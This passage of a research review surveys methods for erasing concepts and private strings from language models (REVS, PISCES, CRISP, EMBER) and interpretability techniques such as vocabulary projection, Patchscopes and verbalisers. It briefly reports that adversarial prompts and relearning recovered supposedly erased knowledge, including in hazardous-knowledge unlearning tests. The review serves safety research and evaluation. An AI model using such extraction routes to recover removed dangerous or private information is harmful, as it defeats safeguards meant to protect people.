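The researchers then applied six fine-tuning methods and two versions of MEMIT, the editing method from the previous section, adapted for removal. To measure the change in a concept vector, they compared its top tokens before and after:

overlap = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in either list)

After fine-tuning, the models' answers about the concept had little in common with the original ones, scoring 0.06 to 0.25 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. But the overlap was 0.96 to 0.99, so the vectors had hardly changed. MEMIT changed them more, with an overlap of 0.59 to 0.81.

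For comparison, the researchers destroyed the concept vector itself, which reduced the overlap to about 0.02 or less. The answers then scored 0.46 in Llama and 0.31 in OLMo, a large drop for a change to one vector. But they were still closer to the original answers than the fine-tuned models' answers were, so other parameters must also hold information about the concept.

The knowledge left in the weights also made the models less secure. In a test of ten concepts in Llama, two of the fine-tuning methods lowered the average activation of the concept vectors from 2.5 to 2.1 and 1.4, respectively. Three of four adversarial prompts raised it again, to as much as 3.1 and 2.2. When the researchers destroyed a concept's vector instead, adversarial prompts recovered very little from Llama, and its answers about other concepts stayed fairly close to the originals.

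The benchmark favours this last approach because it includes only concepts for which damaging one vector makes a clear difference, so Hong and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. The benchmark can show that knowledge remains, by finding an intact concept vector, but it can't confirm that all of the knowledge is gone, because attention heads and other neurons may also hold some of it.

### Removing a private string

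The narrowest erasure task is to stop a model from outputting a particular string, such as an email address. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024), a Technion paper, does this by making just the two rarest tokens in the string less likely, since the model must get every token right to reproduce the string.

For each target token, REVS first finds the layers whose MLP output ranks that token highly when projected onto the vocabulary. Within those layers, it takes the neurons that are most active on the prompt and picks the ones whose output vectors promote the token most. It then edits these neurons one at a time. With n as the neuron's output vector and E as the model's output matrix, the edit has three steps:

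1. Compute the neuron's score for every token in the vocabulary: v = E n.
2. Lower the target token's score in v and leave the others alone.
3. Convert the scores back into a vector, n_new = E⁺ v, where E⁺ is the pseudoinverse of E.

The last step can only approximate the altered scores, because a neuron's vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. REVS therefore repeats the edit with lower and lower scores until the token's rank is low enough. It then edits more neurons until the layer as a whole no longer favours the token or it reaches a set limit.

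The researchers tested REVS on 205 real email addresses and 203 real web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorised in training. They also fine-tuned the model to memorise 200 sentences with invented social security numbers. They scored efficacy by how far the two target tokens had fallen in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, giving the maximum score if at least one was outside the top 100. Specificity was the share of other memorised strings that the model could still recite exactly.

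| | REVS: efficacy | REVS: specificity | Constrained fine-tuning: efficacy | Constrained fine-tuning: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9% | 82.2% | 63.9% | 24.3% |
| Email addresses | 59.7% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| Web addresses | 78.2% | 30.9% | 59.1% | 18.6% |

Among the six methods compared with REVS, constrained fine-tuning had the best combined score on all three datasets. Some of the six beat REVS on a single measure. For instance, a version of MEMIT reached 69.8% efficacy on email addresses, but its specificity was only 20.2%.

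REVS barely affected the model's general knowledge, although accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after it removed the social security numbers. REVS worked much better on these numbers than on data the model had memorised naturally. Its efficacy on email addresses was 59.7%, which means that for at least 40% of them, both target tokens were still among the 100 most likely. Ashuach and colleagues also report that the erased strings were harder to extract after REVS than after competing methods. In these tests, they searched for traces of the strings inside the edited model but did not train it further.

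### Removing the features of one concept

Erasing a whole concept is harder, because no list of strings or individual facts covers everything a model knows about Harry Potter. Destroying whole neurons would also damage other concepts, since many neurons serve several. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that splits each neuron's output vector into features and removes only those that belong to the concept. Three of the five authors are at Tel Aviv University, and the others are at New York University and Oxford.

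PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Those outputs are sums of the neurons' output vectors, so the same autoencoder can also break down each neuron's vector.

The method starts from a few words typical of the concept, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for Greek culture. It projects every feature onto the vocabulary and looks for features that strongly promote or suppress these and similar words. A person then does a final check. In this example, the researchers kept a feature whose top tokens were all forms of "Greek" or "Greece" and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians".

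PISCES then measures how strongly each concept feature is present in each output vector. If f is the feature and M_f is its highest strength in any of them, the method edits neuron i when

strength of f in neuron i ≥ τ · M_f

PISCES replaces that strength with −μ · M_f and rebuilds the vector. Suppose a neuron's vector contains the "Greek" feature with strength 3 and a cooking feature with strength 2, and M_f is 4. With τ = 0.5, the cutoff is 2, so PISCES edits the neuron. With μ = 10, the "Greek" strength becomes −40, while the cooking feature stays at 2. The neuron now makes Greek words less likely whenever it is active. For neurons that act on the concept through negative activations, PISCES reverses the sign. Every rebuilt vector contains a small error, so the cutoff limits the damage by reducing the number of vectors rebuilt.

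The researchers compared PISCES with four other methods by erasing 11 concepts, including baseball, guns and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states for unwanted text move towards random vectors. Another, ELM, trains the model to respond to the concept as if it had no knowledge of it.

To check whether erasure lasted, they trained each edited model on text about the concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions, and then asked the questions again. If accuracy recovers, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. All the figures below are percentages of the original model's score:

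| Model and method | Questions on the concept | Questions on similar topics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Questions on the concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

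PISCES had the lowest accuracy, 7.7%, but given the margins of error this is no real improvement on RMU's 8.3%. Its clear advantage is in relearning, where Llama recovered about two-thirds of what was erased, compared with almost everything after RMU and ELM.

In the abstract of the conference version, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in specificity and 41% in robustness. In the earlier version, which the table is based on, the robustness gain was up to 38%. Each figure is the largest gain over any leading rival. On Llama, PISCES improved on RMU by less than one point on similar topics and by 28 points on relearning.

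PISCES depends on the autoencoder having learned suitable features. It worked well for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which lacked them. Removing more features also tended to harm general knowledge more.

### Training features to stay inactive

PISCES weakens a feature in the edited neurons whatever the text is about. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is meant to turn features off only where they do harm. Three of its five authors, including Belinkov, are at the Technion.

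CRISP requires two collections of text, one with the unwanted knowledge and one with harmless knowledge from the same field. It runs the model on both and records the activity of each SAE feature. It first selects the features that are active on many more tokens of the unwanted text than of the harmless text. From these, it keeps the ones with a high ratio of total activation:

ratio = (total activation on unwanted text) / (total activation on harmless text)

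It then fine-tunes a small set of added weights to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

loss = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

The first penalty rises when the chosen features are active on the unwanted text. The second rises when hidden states on the harmless text move away from those of the original model. The third does the same for a few harmless sentences about the unwanted subject, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

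Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, where random guessing scores about 25%. On the biosecurity questions, CRISP reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU and 41.4% for ELM. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP, 67.8% with RMU and 62.2% with ELM. On Gemma 2 2B, RMU and ELM removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge, but CRISP preserved more ordinary biology.

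All three methods reduced fluency. On a scale from 0 to 2, Llama's fluency score for text about biology fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP, 0.56 with RMU and 0.25 with ELM. After ELM, the model sometimes produced strings of "blah".

CRISP scored 5 to 34 points higher than rival methods on biosecurity, on an overall measure that combines unlearning, retained knowledge and fluency. But a model can score well on this measure without forgetting anything. The original Llama scored 56.6 on biosecurity, higher than RMU's 52.5 and not far below CRISP's 60.1. On cybersecurity, the original Gemma had the highest score of all, though it also had less to erase, since it answered only 33.9% of those questions correctly before unlearning. On a separate Harry Potter test with Llama, CRISP erased more than RMU but had a lower overall score.

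Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may survive in other parts of the model, and they leave resistance to extraction for future work. The EMBER paper reports the first figures on how well CRISP resists relearning.

### Editing the embeddings as well

PISCES and RMU change the MLP layers, and CRISP works on features of the hidden states. None of them edits the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its starting vector. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), all at Tel Aviv University, suspected that this table helps models relearn erased knowledge. Even after perfect erasure elsewhere, "Hogwarts" would still enter the network with a vector similar to that of "Dumbledore". The paper's method, EMBER, edits those vectors and can be added to other erasure methods.

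EMBER takes 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia, and collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them. It then looks for a small set of directions z_1, z_2 and so on, 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama, that can approximately rebuild every embedding:

e_t ≈ y_1t z_1 + y_2t z_2 + y_3t z_3 + …

Each direction can contribute to only 1% of the tokens, so it tends to represent something that a few related tokens share. EMBER keeps directions whose average weight is more than twice as high for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes what each direction's tokens have in common, without knowing the target, and in a separate step judges whether the description matches the concept. On average, about two directions per concept remain for Gemma and three for Llama. EMBER subtracts them:

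e_t,new = e_t − δ · (sum of y_it z_i over the concept's directions)

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the part that the method found. Larger values often worked better.

The edit affects fewer than 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary. Because it removes only part of each embedding, a token can keep its other meanings. After Suslik and colleagues erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still described Prince Harry correctly, but asked for more context when asked about the main character in Harry Potter.

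They tested EMBER on 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions, in combination with RMU, with CRISP and with SNMF, a method of their own. SNMF finds groups of MLP neurons that are active together on the concept and removes their shared directions from the weights. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after relearning | Similar topics |
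|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.4 | – | 92.4 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 |

The most durable result, 35%, therefore comes from combining two methods. EMBER alone left Llama with 45.8% on the concept questions. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 59 points above that. A model at 35% has kept or regained 10 of those points, compared with 45 for RMU and 51 for CRISP. Adding EMBER had a smaller effect on Gemma, where it reduced relearned accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

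When the researchers added random noise to the same tokens' embeddings in Llama, accuracy on the concept stayed at 76.9%, so the gains depend on how the embeddings are changed.

Erasure mostly harms answers that involve words closely tied to the concept. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Methods that didn't edit the embeddings also gave most of their incoherent answers on such words. EMBER edits only English tokens, so the concept may survive in other languages. It also leaves the output matrix unchanged, because even small changes there badly damaged the model's writing.

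### Which method works best?

Whether a model seems to have lost knowledge depends partly on how researchers test it. Suslik and colleagues compared PISCES with the other methods on eight concepts. When Llama had to write the answer itself, PISCES cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 5.3%, about as low as RMU and CRISP did. When Llama chose among four answers, PISCES cut its accuracy from 86.2% to 51.5%, while RMU cut it to 25.2% and CRISP to 38.3%. After PISCES, the model could often still recognise facts that it no longer produced. Adding EMBER lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 33.5%. These tests used settings chosen for multiple-choice questions, which may have put PISCES at a disadvantage, but the model's multiple-choice accuracy after PISCES was even higher with settings chosen for written answers.

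The best evidence that CRISP limits side effects comes from the biology test, where it preserved nearly all the harmless knowledge. Its advantage was less consistent on the EMBER paper's 18 concepts. On Llama, RMU did better than CRISP both at removing the concept and at preserving similar topics, the reverse of the biology result. The ranking of two methods can evidently change with the choice of concepts, questions and settings.

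SNMF with EMBER looks strongest on resistance to relearning, at least on Llama. However, its 35% can't be compared with the 65.4% for PISCES, because the PISCES figure is a share of the original model's accuracy on written answers, while the EMBER figure is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The two papers also used different sets of concepts.

REVS can't be ranked against the other three because it erases particular strings, and its tests measure how likely the model is to produce certain tokens. The two relearning studies covered subjects such as baseball, Harry Potter and heroin, using text and questions based largely on Wikipedia. CRISP's test on expert biosecurity knowledge did not include relearning, so these experiments don't show whether erasure of the most dangerous material lasts.

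These papers also don't answer the objection raised by ConceptVectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took five of their concepts from that benchmark but judged PISCES by the model's behaviour, not by the change in the concept vectors. Relearning is a stricter behavioural test than asking questions once, and a low score is good evidence that less knowledge remains, but it can't show that none does. On this evidence, no method erases a concept completely and permanently, though the newer ones leave much less to recover. All of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

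### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

Even complete erasure might not make a model safe. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that dangerous knowledge often has helpful uses too, and that a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. Erasing all the pieces would make the model much less useful for medicine or computer security, but leaving them in place may let it reconstruct what the developer removed. Geva, one of the paper's 19 authors, provided feedback and advice, according to its statement of contributions.

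This objection complicates the usual standard of success. CRISP did well partly because Llama still knew ordinary biology, which a model would also need to reconstruct the erased material. Llama's near-chance score on the biosecurity questions suggests that it did not reconstruct the material when it had to pick an answer directly. A more capable model that reasons at length before answering might, so a test of erasure for safety purposes would have to include such models.

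Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can conflict with other safeguards. For example, a model may need some knowledge of a danger to recognise and refuse a harmful request. They conclude that unlearning may not be a comprehensive solution for AI safety.

Their argument is weaker for private data. A model can't infer a random social security number from general knowledge, so removing the stored number removes the risk. Email addresses are less clear, because a model can sometimes infer one from a person's name and employer.

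## How are hidden states and weights translated into words?

Researchers at Tel Aviv University have extended vocabulary projection, previously applied to hidden states and neurons' output vectors, to nearly every part of a transformer. They have also helped develop methods that produce whole sentences instead of lists of tokens. A readable description can still be wrong, and the papers differ in how well they test for this.

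### Reading weights as tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed reading all of a model's weights through its vocabulary, without running the model on any text. Three of the four authors were at Tel Aviv University, and Geva was at Ai2.

A neuron's output vector is the easy case, because the model adds it to the hidden state. The model never adds the input vector u to anything. It only takes the dot product of u with the hidden state h. Dar and colleagues rewrote this dot product in terms of tokens:

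u · h = (E⁺ᵀ u) · (E h)

Here E h is the hidden state's list of token scores, and E⁺ is the pseudoinverse of E, as in REVS. The other factor, E⁺ᵀ u, is a matching list for the neuron, showing which tokens in the hidden state activate it. In practice the researchers used the simpler E u, because people read only the top of such a list, and the top tokens of the exact version represented the vector poorly. The same step turns an attention head's matrices into tables of token pairs.

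For GPT-2 medium, the researchers printed the highest-scoring pairs for a few of the 384 attention heads, which they chose by hand. Some of these heads linked words by gender or geography, and others joined parts of words. Their example neurons came from the roughly 5% whose input and output vectors shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, so these examples don't show how readable a typical neuron is.

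Dar and colleagues compared two BERT models, an older type of transformer, using a test that did not depend on picking good examples. The models had the same vocabulary but different random starting weights. The researchers projected both models' weights onto the vocabulary and paired the layers whose projections were most similar. Most layers matched the layer at the same depth in the other model, whereas without projection the pairs looked random. The researchers had less success using the shared vocabulary to feed one GPT-2 model's hidden states into the top layers of another, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did not clearly beat guessing.

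### What does an attention head do?

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single attention head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method called MAPS for finding patterns in it. Their table is

M = E W_VO U

Geva and colleagues used nearly the same table in their 2023 study of fact recall, but with the embeddings in place of the output matrix U. Row s holds the scores for input token s.

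To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they collected pairs such as France and Paris, and calculated

score = (pairs in which t is among the k highest entries in row s) / (all pairs)

For most relations k was 10, or 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. If the capital is among the top ten for 20 of 50 countries, the head scores 0.4. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 0.15. They covered 20 relations, including antonyms, past tenses and translation into French, in six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

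They then compared these scores with how the heads behaved when models ran. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output promoted "London". For the country-to-capital relation, the correlation between this measure and the score from the weights was 0.85. Correlations were also strong for most other relations, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter. A head's behavior in context can evidently differ from what one would predict from its weights.

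In the other test, they switched off up to 150 of the heads with the highest scores for a relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, as percentages of correct answers:

| Relation | Unchanged model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91, 74 |
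| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |

The heads for capitals seem quite specialised. Removing the heads for comparatives also damaged other tasks, which is unsurprising because MAPS often found several relations in one head. The performance drops were often smaller in the Llama models.

MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head's matrix stretches most, lists the five tokens each one promotes, and prompts GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in two models. One head, for example, mapped "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". People checked a sample and found that GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases.

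The method covers what a head writes but not which earlier tokens it attends to. It also captures only operations on pairs of single tokens. This may explain why it found fewer patterns in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in a format that suits the output vocabulary.

### Splitting a neuron into channels

A neuron that serves several concepts gives a mixed token list. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such neurons into more readable directions with a method called ROTATE. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a list. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

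kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

The kurtosis is about 98 if one token in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0, but only 1 if half the tokens score 1 and half score −1. The researchers suspected that a neuron devoted to one concept would have high kurtosis, because such a neuron would strongly affect only a few tokens. They checked this on the concept vectors from the erasure benchmark described earlier, and the median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and than 95% in OLMo 7B.

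ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby vector v that minimises

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours a sharply peaked token list, and the rest of the formula keeps v close to w. After ROTATE finds a vector, which the researchers call a channel, it hides the tokens that dominate that channel and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector.

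The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote some sentences that matched the description and some neutral ones. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching sentences. In Llama, 71% of channels passed in one layer and 58% in the other, compared with at most 49% and 46% of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In Gemma, fewer than half of the channels passed, but they still did better than the SAE features.

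They also removed channels from the weights. When they removed the input channel that best matched a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell almost to zero, while removing other channels made little difference. Part of this drop follows from the design, because they had matched texts to channels by how well each text's hidden state aligned with the channel. For output vectors, they prompted the model to repeat what the vector represented. Removing a channel made its tokens 87–90% less frequent in the replies, and removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. This shows that the channels can be separated when the model reads the vector, but it doesn't show how they affect ordinary text.

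The combined channel descriptions explained a neuron better than descriptions written from the texts that activate it most. A language model judge preferred ROTATE's description in 63–69% of comparisons on texts that activated the neuron moderately strongly. On the texts that activated it most strongly, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combines activating texts with a token list.

### What later layers do to the signal

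All three methods project weights directly onto the vocabulary and skip the layers in between. The earlier formula for how a neuron changes a token's probability has the same limitation. A neuron in layer 5 may promote "Paris" directly, but later layers also receive its output and may amplify, cancel or transform it.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, a paper from universities in Singapore, China and Hong Kong, account for these layers with a matrix J. It estimates how a small change at one point in the model alters the final hidden state, averaged over a set of prompts. The token scores for a weight vector w are then

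scores = E J w

Direct projection is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, as if the later layers did nothing. In tests on nine models, DV-Lens correctly predicted 98% of the time whether a small change would raise or lower a token's score. But J is an average, so it may not describe what happens on a particular prompt. DV-Lens also requires running the model, while ROTATE and MAPS read the weights without running it.

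An accurate token list may still be hard to understand. For one group of MLP weights in Mistral 7B, the top tokens included "terrain", "slope" and "landscape". For another they were "&", "display", "entertainment" and "Choice", which have no obvious theme.

### What triggers a feature and what it does

Researchers usually name SAE features from the texts that activate them most. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) showed that this method can miss what a feature does. One of their features is active on text about competition in business and finance, but when they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so a description of it needs to include both the texts that activate it and the word it promotes.

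Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual method with two alternatives. The first projects the feature onto the vocabulary. The second amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random snippets of text and records which tokens' scores change most. Unlike projection, the second method takes later layers into account.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not, and the researchers measured whether the first group activated it more. For the output test, they separately amplified the feature and two random ones while the model wrote text, and a judge had to pick out the text that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

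The usual method did better on the input test and worse on the output test. On the output test for SAE features of Gemma 2's hidden states, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with its descriptions, compared with 57% for vocabulary projection and 55% for amplification. Combining the methods gave the best results on both tests in most settings. Scores were much lower for features of MLP layers, perhaps because these layers change the hidden state only gradually.

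The researchers also compared two descriptions of each of 100 features by hand, one from activating texts and one from projection. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

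Token lists also helped activate "dead" features, which had not responded to any text in a large collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features of hidden states, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases the prompt was just a start marker and one token, so the original collection may have lacked the right words. These methods can't describe a feature that no token expresses, such as one that tracks a word's position in the text.

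### Features made from groups of neurons

An SAE learns features that are not tied to particular neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) instead built features from the neurons themselves. The EMBER researchers later used this method, SNMF, for erasure.

They ran a model on a collection of text and recorded how active every neuron in one MLP layer was on every token. This gives a large table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. SNMF approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

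A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one token. Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 3). If the neurons' activations on a token are 4, 1 and 3, the token contains 2 units of the first feature and 1 of the second.

The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The weights in Z can be negative because neurons' activations often are. SNMF also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero, which keeps the groups of neurons small. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the tokens with the largest values in its row of Y. Multiplying the feature by the layer's second matrix gives the direction it adds to the hidden state.

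In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three-quarters of the features matched sentences about their concept better than neutral sentences. This standard is lenient because any positive difference counted. Large public SAEs did about as well, but SAEs with the same size and training text as this method did worse. Shafran and colleagues consider steering the stronger test, and a later section covers those results.

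Features for related concepts share neurons. Those for different weekdays had a common core, plus a few neurons that promoted one day or suppressed the others. When the researchers applied SNMF to the features themselves, those for Python and JavaScript combined into one for programming. But SNMF can find a concept only if it occurs in the collected text, and the researchers have to choose the number of features in advance.

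### Asking the model to read its own hidden state

Token lists are a poor way to express something like "the first wife of Prince Charles". *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to put a hidden state into words. All five authors were at Google Research, and one of them, Geva, was also at Tel Aviv University.

The method uses a source prompt, which produces the hidden state h, and a target prompt, which encourages the model to describe whatever appears at a placeholder such as "x". While the model processes the target prompt, the researchers replace the placeholder's hidden state at a chosen layer with f(h) and let the model continue. The mapping f can leave h unchanged or convert it to suit another layer or another model.

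In one example, the source prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales". The target prompt listed three other subjects with short descriptions and ended with "x". The researchers took the hidden state at "Wales" from different layers of Vicuna 13B and put it into the same layer of the second run:

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
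| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The model seems to start with Wales and gradually take in the earlier words of the name.

Vocabulary projection is a special case of this method. If f leaves h unchanged and the target layer is the last one, only multiplication by the output matrix and softmax remain, so the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens, another existing method, also targets the last layer but uses a trained mapping, f(h) = A h + b. To decode next-word predictions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat". From layer 10 upwards, this predicted the model's eventual next token better than vocabulary projection or the tuned lens in all four models they tested. It had no advantage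 in the first ten layers.

They also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six and worse on one. It identified a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. The scoring favored Patchscopes, because it counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of target layer. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

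A more basic problem with interpreting such results is that the layers after the patch can add information. If the hidden state only identifies the company, those layers can still supply the name of the person who runs it. Likewise, Diana's dates may not have been in the hidden state at layer 6. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the model can decode the answer from the hidden state with the help of its remaining layers. The second run does at least rule out help from other words in the source prompt.

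Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) applied InSPEcT, a version of Patchscopes, to "soft prompts", which are vectors trained to make a model perform a task. Earlier attempts to project these vectors onto the vocabulary could give arbitrary or contradictory text. InSPEcT often produced an accurate description of the task, and the descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more effective. This is some evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors, since the model's own guesses would have no obvious reason to improve as the soft prompts did.

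### Training a model to describe activations

An ordinary language model is not trained to read hidden states inserted into it, and Barez and colleagues warn that inserting one can distort or lose part of what it represents. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a model to read them. Each training example consists of a hidden state, a question about it and the correct answer. In one example, the hidden state comes from an instruction to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris", the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. After training on many such examples, the model, called a verbaliser, should be able to answer questions about new hidden states.

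Researchers outside the three Israeli universities have since broadened the training of verbalisers. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), earlier verbalisers learned narrow tasks, such as explaining SAE features or a model's beliefs about its user, and their tests were equally narrow. The paper trains a verbaliser on more diverse questions and tests it on practical tasks very different from the training data. Predictive Concept Decoders, from 2026, also use more diverse data.

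Broader training makes a verbaliser more useful, but its answers may still not describe the model's internal state. A hidden state usually contains enough information to reconstruct much of the original text, so a verbaliser could reconstruct the text and answer as any capable reader would. In the hubris example, this would give the right answer without revealing whether the model intended to follow the instruction. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing to what the input text already revealed. Barez and colleagues, whose survey also covers later studies, call such shortcuts severe and prevalent in existing verbalisers.

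A high score therefore needs to be compared with that of a similar model that sees only the text. The comparison is most informative when the text doesn't give away the answer. One possible test uses the private signal described earlier, which helps predict whether a particular model will recall a fact correctly. If a verbaliser reads hidden states, it should predict this better than a model that sees only the question. The signal is small, so the test would need many questions, and success would show only that the verbaliser can report this one property.

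## Which inputs and components produced an answer?

Attribution assigns credit for a particular output to parts of the input, such as words or image regions, or to components of the model, such as attention heads and neurons. Token lists and verbalisers instead describe what a vector represents.

### Why attention weights mislead

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) explains why attention weights are a poor guide to which inputs produced an answer, even though they show how much each position draws on every other. All three were at Tel Aviv University, and Wolf was also at Facebook AI Research.

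An attention weight shows how much of a vector a head copies, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with it. It also can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the weights give the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Rollout, an existing method, multiplies the attention weights of all the layers together, as if each layer passed information on linearly. In the researchers' tests, it often highlighted irrelevant parts of the input.

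Their own method works backwards from the output. It gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and divides this among the values that produced it, layer by layer. Each value gets a share in proportion to its contribution, and negative contributions get nothing. If three values contribute 3, 1 and −2, their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

The method uses a separate rule where a layer adds its output to the hidden state. If the hidden state holds 1,000 and the layer adds −999, the sum is 1, so proportional shares would be 1,000 and −999. These shares correctly add up to 1, but their size makes the calculation unstable. The method therefore rescales them so that the hidden state and the layer's output each get about half.

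Every attention weight now has a relevance R. It also has a gradient ∇A, which measures how much the score of the chosen class would change if the weight changed slightly. For each layer b, the method multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers:

Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b × R_b)⁺

C = Ā_1 · Ā_2 · … · Ā_B

The identity matrix I represents what each token retains as layers add to its hidden state. Rollout has the same form but uses plain attention weights instead of the products. The researchers explain a classification by reading the row of C for the token from which the model predicts.

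They tested the method on a transformer that classifies images. In two tests, they removed pixels from 50,000 images in order of relevance and tracked the classifier's accuracy. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. In the third test, they compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

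| Method | Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% |
| Relevance alone, last layer | 19.6 | 50.5 | 76.3% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% |

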